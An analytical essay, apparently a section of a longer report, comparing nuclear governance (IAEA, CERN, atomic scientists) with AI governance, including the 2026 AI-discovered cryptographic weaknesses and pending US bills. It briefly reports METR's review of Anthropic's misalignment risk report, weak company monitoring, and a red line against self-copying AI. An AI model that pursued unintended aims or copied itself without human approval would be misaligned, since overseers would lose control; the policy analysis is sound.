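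Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only what a country declares. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme, some of it at Tuwaitha itself. Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with magnets, the method Oak Ridge used in 1945.

The agency's members then confirmed that it could ask to inspect undeclared sites, and in 1997 they approved the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could now wipe dust from surfaces, and a laboratory can find traces of enriched uranium in it long after the work has stopped. North Korea had meanwhile shown the limits of detection. In 1992 the agency's measurements did not match the country's account of its plutonium, but North Korea refused a special inspection. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

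The promise of peaceful technology also carried a risk of spreading weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Vermeer accepts that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although the program also produced much of the system that later limited that spread.

### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Supporters of the idea see the agency as evidence that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, make this general argument in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They write that governments have dealt with global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI.

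The objections Hatz collected include the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the agency's own trouble with enforcement. The idea also has critics outside the West. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called such an agency unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

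AI Frontiers describes the whole system around the IAEA as an export cartel, and argues that this model cannot work for AI because no group of countries controls anything that others could not eventually get elsewhere. This description conflates inspection with export control. The IAEA checks what countries do with nuclear material, while a separate group of supplier countries, formed in 1974, sets the rules for exports. An AI agency could inspect data centres even if nobody restricted chip sales, though it would then have less to offer and fewer ways to find out who owned the chips.

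Writers on AI also often confuse two kinds of inspection. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's checks on civilian programmes within countries from the checks that rival powers negotiate on each other's weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections, although they have volunteered some civilian plants. A close copy of the treaty for AI would require inspections in nearly every country except the United States and China, which have most of the computing power. To restrain those two, designers would do better to study arms control treaties, in which each side had something the other wanted to limit.

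The original agency also depended on a bargain in which many countries accepted inspectors partly because they wanted reactors and fuel. Vermeer suggests that an AI agency could similarly share the benefits of AI with countries that do not build their own. But the offer is less attractive if those countries can download a model that is nearly as good.

Many critics add that the world has no shared sense of danger from AI like the one that followed Hiroshima. They are probably right, but that sense of danger was not enough in 1946. Hatz cites a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that attributes the later success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' interests. By the 1960s each could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. That bargain is now under strain. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, reports that the treaty's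 review conference in spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. She also finds that states have almost never given up weapons they still valued.

Designers of AI institutions can still learn several things from the IAEA. It defined its detection goal as an amount of nuclear material and a time, so that people could judge whether it was succeeding. It began with a few reactors and gained wider powers as governments got used to inspectors. It also separates finding a violation from punishing one, which leaves the inspectors with a mostly technical job. An AI agency should have the right to look for undeclared sites from the start, since the IAEA learned from Iraq that declarations were not enough.

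The slow growth of those powers would be much harder to copy. The Additional Protocol came forty years after the Statute entered into force and six years after the discoveries in Iraq, while AI models change within months. Preparation could save some of that time. In a study described by Hatz, Mauricio Baker thinks that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if researchers concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Panda and McKeon also recommend doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely, although they expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons. The test ban supports both points, since seismologists were ready for it decades before governments were.

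LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. A government that cannot inspect its own companies' data centres can offer little to a foreign inspector. The Brussels Times reports that in September 2026 President Trump and a group of executives reached an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

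### CERN as a model

CERN began with physicists who wanted better equipment. In December 1949 Louis de Broglie of France called for a European laboratory to do work that no single country could afford. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded a UNESCO conference in Florence to support regional laboratories. Pierre Auger, a French physicist at UNESCO, and Edoardo Amaldi of Rome then worked out a plan for a large particle accelerator. Niels Bohr preferred to start from existing institutes such as his own in Copenhagen, which housed CERN's theorists until 1957.

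Twelve countries signed CERN's convention in 1953, and it came into force the following year. Each member has one vote on the governing council and pays roughly according to its national income. The convention states that CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results public. CERN also benefited from the openness of a rival American laboratory, Brookhaven. In 1952 physicists planning CERN's main accelerator visited Brookhaven and heard about a new way to focus a beam of particles. They redesigned their machine to reach more than twice the energy they had first planned, and it started running in 1959.

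The founders could agree on all this because particle physics had almost no commercial or military value, so governments lost no weapon or market by sharing it. Advanced AI built by a shared laboratory would have both kinds of value from the first day, and the laboratory's members would argue about who could use the results. Publishing everything, including a model's weights, could also give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them. The laboratory could publish its safety research and keep the weights secret, but it would then need guards, clearances and rules about access, which CERN's founders had deliberately avoided.

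CERN has never had any authority over other laboratories, and Brookhaven was free to compete with it. An AI laboratory modelled on CERN could not stop a company from training whatever it liked, and if it tried to build the most capable models itself, it would become another competitor. Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want it to be the only place where the most dangerous work is allowed. That is much closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would have had a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Such a laboratory would need inspectors and penalties, which CERN never had, and the consent of the governments and companies that would have to stop that work.

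CERN is a better model for the narrower task of giving independent researchers computers to test AI models and study how to make them safer. CERN's founders bought equipment that no university could afford, and many AI researchers outside the large companies cannot afford the computers they need. Governments could share the cost of a laboratory that provides them, with one vote for each member and contributions based on national income. The laboratory could also train inspectors for an AI agency and keep their knowledge current through research, as the Acheson–Lilienthal board wanted its Authority to do.

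## AI researchers' governance roles compared with those of the nuclear scientists

Any inspectorate or shared laboratory for AI would need staff who understand the most advanced models, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies that build them. The nuclear scientists worked for the government, for universities, or for contractors whose main customer for this work was the government.

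### Employment and independence

Industry was involved in nuclear policy too. Two of the five men who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report came from Monsanto and General Electric, and General Electric took over running Hanford later in 1946. But neither company could sell plutonium to the public, and a Los Alamos physicist did not put the value of his own shares at risk by arguing for international control.

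AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, according to a photo caption in Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. A researcher with shares who tells a senator that a model is too dangerous to sell may be arguing against his own financial interest.

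It is hard to know how much to discount what an AI company's researchers say. Reassurance helps the company sell its products, but a warning can help it too, by making the product sound powerful or by encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. These researchers depend on the businesses that officials want to regulate. The nuclear scientists also had interests, but much of their funding came from the government they were advising, so the main danger was that they would tell officials what the officials wanted to hear.

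Nuclear scientists and AI researchers also face different penalties for dissent. Oppenheimer lost his clearance but kept his post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. A researcher at an AI company can lose a job, access to the models and sometimes money already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they already held. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused anyway, and OpenAI dropped the terms after the report appeared.

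AI researchers have one advantage that nobody at Los Alamos had: a dissenter can usually find work at a rival company. But a researcher who leaves the industry soon falls behind because companies release new models every few months, whereas what Szilard knew about the bomb in 1946 stayed useful for years.

The flow of information between experts and government has also reversed. In 1945 the Army owned the secrets of the bomb and Congress had to ask the Army's scientists to explain them, whereas in 2026 the AI companies own the secrets. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had been talking privately with officials since the summer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications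 and intercepts foreign ones, apparently learned of the danger from the companies.

The best argument for keeping company experts involved is that they can test models before release. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers found the weaknesses in tests of unreleased models, which a university professor could not have run. If governments listened only to people with no financial interest in AI, they would exclude most of those who know what the newest models can do.

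Governments still need outsiders to check what company experts tell them. A post on the Cryptography Engineering blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that some results are easy to verify. If an attack breaks a scheme completely, the company can release the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers the secret keys. A method that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to judge. A computer can check a proof that the method works, but it often takes a human expert to tell whether the theorem as written means what the company thinks it means.

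### Current examples of each role

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About thirty governments nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises research and recommends no policies.

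The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 members for three years, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals, and their annual summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

Neither group makes recommendations, so governments with opposing policies can more easily accept the same account of the science. The UN's scientific committee won such acceptance in 1946. But it relied largely on published material, and the new groups have the same limitation. They could not have assessed the cryptographic weaknesses, because the companies had shared the details only with the US government.

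Government testers can see more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with the companies and was among the first to hear about the cryptographic findings. Governments can also hire experts away from companies, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. But the most powerful testers may be at the NSA. According to VandeHei, it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it is not entirely clear why officials keep it quiet. He names no sources, so his account is hard to check. If he is right, voters know least about the experts who have the most influence over AI releases.

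Outside reviewers can publish their conclusions, but they depend on being invited to do the review. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

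METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Eisenhower's science advisers similarly checked the claims of government agencies, but they reported to a president who could overrule those agencies. METR can publish a criticism, but Anthropic decides how to respond and whether to invite METR back.

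Public campaigners do not need an invitation to take part. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but the listing went ahead.

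The atomic scientists of 1945 opposed a bill, and the Argonne physicists opposed a missile base. The statement judges one company, which gives legislators less to act on, although it may influence investors and people deciding where to work. The range of signers makes it harder to dismiss as the view of one faction, but such a broad group would probably struggle to agree on a law.

The closest counterpart to the Pugwash conferences is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. Its best-known participants include Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. No treaty has followed, but that proves little so soon, since the Anti-Ballistic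 Missile Treaty came fifteen years after the first Pugwash conference. A more serious difficulty is that many participants are professors. Soviet scientists at Pugwash could at least report back to the government that owned the missiles, whereas professors may persuade their governments without persuading the companies that build AI systems.

### The dispute over AI and cryptography

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve some of them. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different problems.

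In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing what its models found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published further results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. One result was an attack that would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

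Anthropic and OpenAI instead reported another set of findings, on cryptography already in use, privately to the government. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies revealed that the findings existed and said they did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch to post-quantum encryption faster.

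The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, summarises a later report by Reuters on three rules the agency was considering:

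- Company researchers would need US security clearances to continue this work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any new code-breaking discovery.
- Companies would have to limit their commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

What happened is still unclear. Wheatley writes that Anthropic paused in October and that Google and OpenAI followed in November, but dates the order to halt that supposedly caused these pauses to about the beginning of December. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause.

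Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned. But they defended the research itself, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

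Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or said how badly the findings weakened them. Without those details, people online spread rumours that RSA, one of the most common encryption systems, was broken and that banks would be vulnerable within weeks (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to Wheatley.

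Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues against slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she welcomes cooperation with security agencies and accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully so that others have time to fix the problem. But she distinguishes delaying disclosure from delaying discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed, so halting these attempts would only leave weaknesses unfound. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

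Good evidence supports her second point. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and some experts estimate that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones. If the Americans had made the main discoveries by the summer, a Chinese laboratory 90 days behind might have been able to make them in the autumn. The two companies don't expect to finish protecting even their own systems until 2027. However, the 90-day estimate may not apply to unreleased models, and VandeHei reports that breaking the encryption would still take a great deal of computing power.

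Goldwasser's argument is weaker when research can be stolen. American intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work, in which case more research in America could speed up China's progress. Klaus Fuchs helped the Soviet Union in this way. The case for restricting work on complete, usable attacks is therefore stronger than the case for restricting the search for weaknesses. That distinction would be difficult to enforce, because finding a weakness is often the first part of developing an attack.

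### The fission papers and the cryptography findings

| | Fission, 1939–40 | Cryptography, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sought restraint | Szilard and a few colleagues, later a committee of scientists | The NSA, according to reports it disputes |
| What they wanted to stop | Publication | Reportedly, the research itself |
| Who decides what to publish | Physicists and journal editors | The companies, in consultation with the government |
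| Who might not cooperate | Joliot's group in Paris | AI laboratories outside the United States |
| What publication offers defenders | Almost nothing | A reason and some time to replace weak systems |

In both cases, separate groups made similar discoveries at nearly the same time, and a few people tried to keep them from a hostile government. The secrecy itself also revealed information. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a bomb was a serious possibility, and pressed Moscow harder to act. In 2026 the NSA announced that the findings existed, so foreign code-breakers did not have to infer this from missing papers. The companies also gave rivals a hint about where to look by saying that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

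The most important difference is that cryptography can be repaired. Publishing the number of neutrons released in fission did not make any city safer, so secrecy could only give the Allies time to build a bomb first. A cryptographic weakness is worth keeping secret until people have replaced the weak system, after which secrecy matters much less. Replacing the system does not protect encrypted messages that a spy agency may have already recorded, which it could still read once it can break the old system.

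In 1940 the physicists also had a better way to decide what to withhold, because Gregory Breit's reviewers were scientists. In 2026 the companies consult the government, and the NSA has a conflict of interest because it might want to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". A committee of outside cryptographers with access to the findings could give an independent opinion on when to publish.

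Security clearances would also make the arrangement worse. All three companies employ researchers from many countries, and experts told Reuters that foreign staff could lose access to their own work. Neither Szilard nor Fermi was an American citizen in 1939, so a similar rule could have excluded both. Clearances would also extend the power the government used against Oppenheimer to people it does not employ.

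### Experts' standing in the bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What it would change for experts |
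| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Their evaluations could lead the government to block a model, but they would have no binding federal safety standards to apply |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside the companies |

Outside experts usually see a company's unreleased models only with the company's consent. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the company by law. They would have a stronger position than the General Advisory Committee, which could only advise. Evaluators would not make the final decision on a release under these proposals either, but they would work for a regulator that could stop one.

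The MONITOR Act might help cautious experts most, because a model would stay unreleased until the government approved it. An expert with doubts could hold up the release while officials looked into them. If a regulator instead had to step in to block a model, the expert would have to persuade officials to act against a company that was ready to sell. The nuclear scientists had their clearest influence when they could delay something, and this bill would build a delay into the law. It would also give companies a strong reason to influence who becomes an evaluator.

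The proposals would do less for METR and other outside reviewers, who would still need an invitation unless the new regulator hired them. Company researchers who want to report a danger already have some protection under a California law in force since January 2026, and none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it early in 2027, evaluators might not arrive until the second half of 2028, so the NSA's private dealings with the companies would probably continue until then. If VandeHei is right that the administration already turns models back in secret, the regulator would take over a power the government already uses. Congress would then have to decide how much of that work to make public, as it did with atomic energy in 1946.
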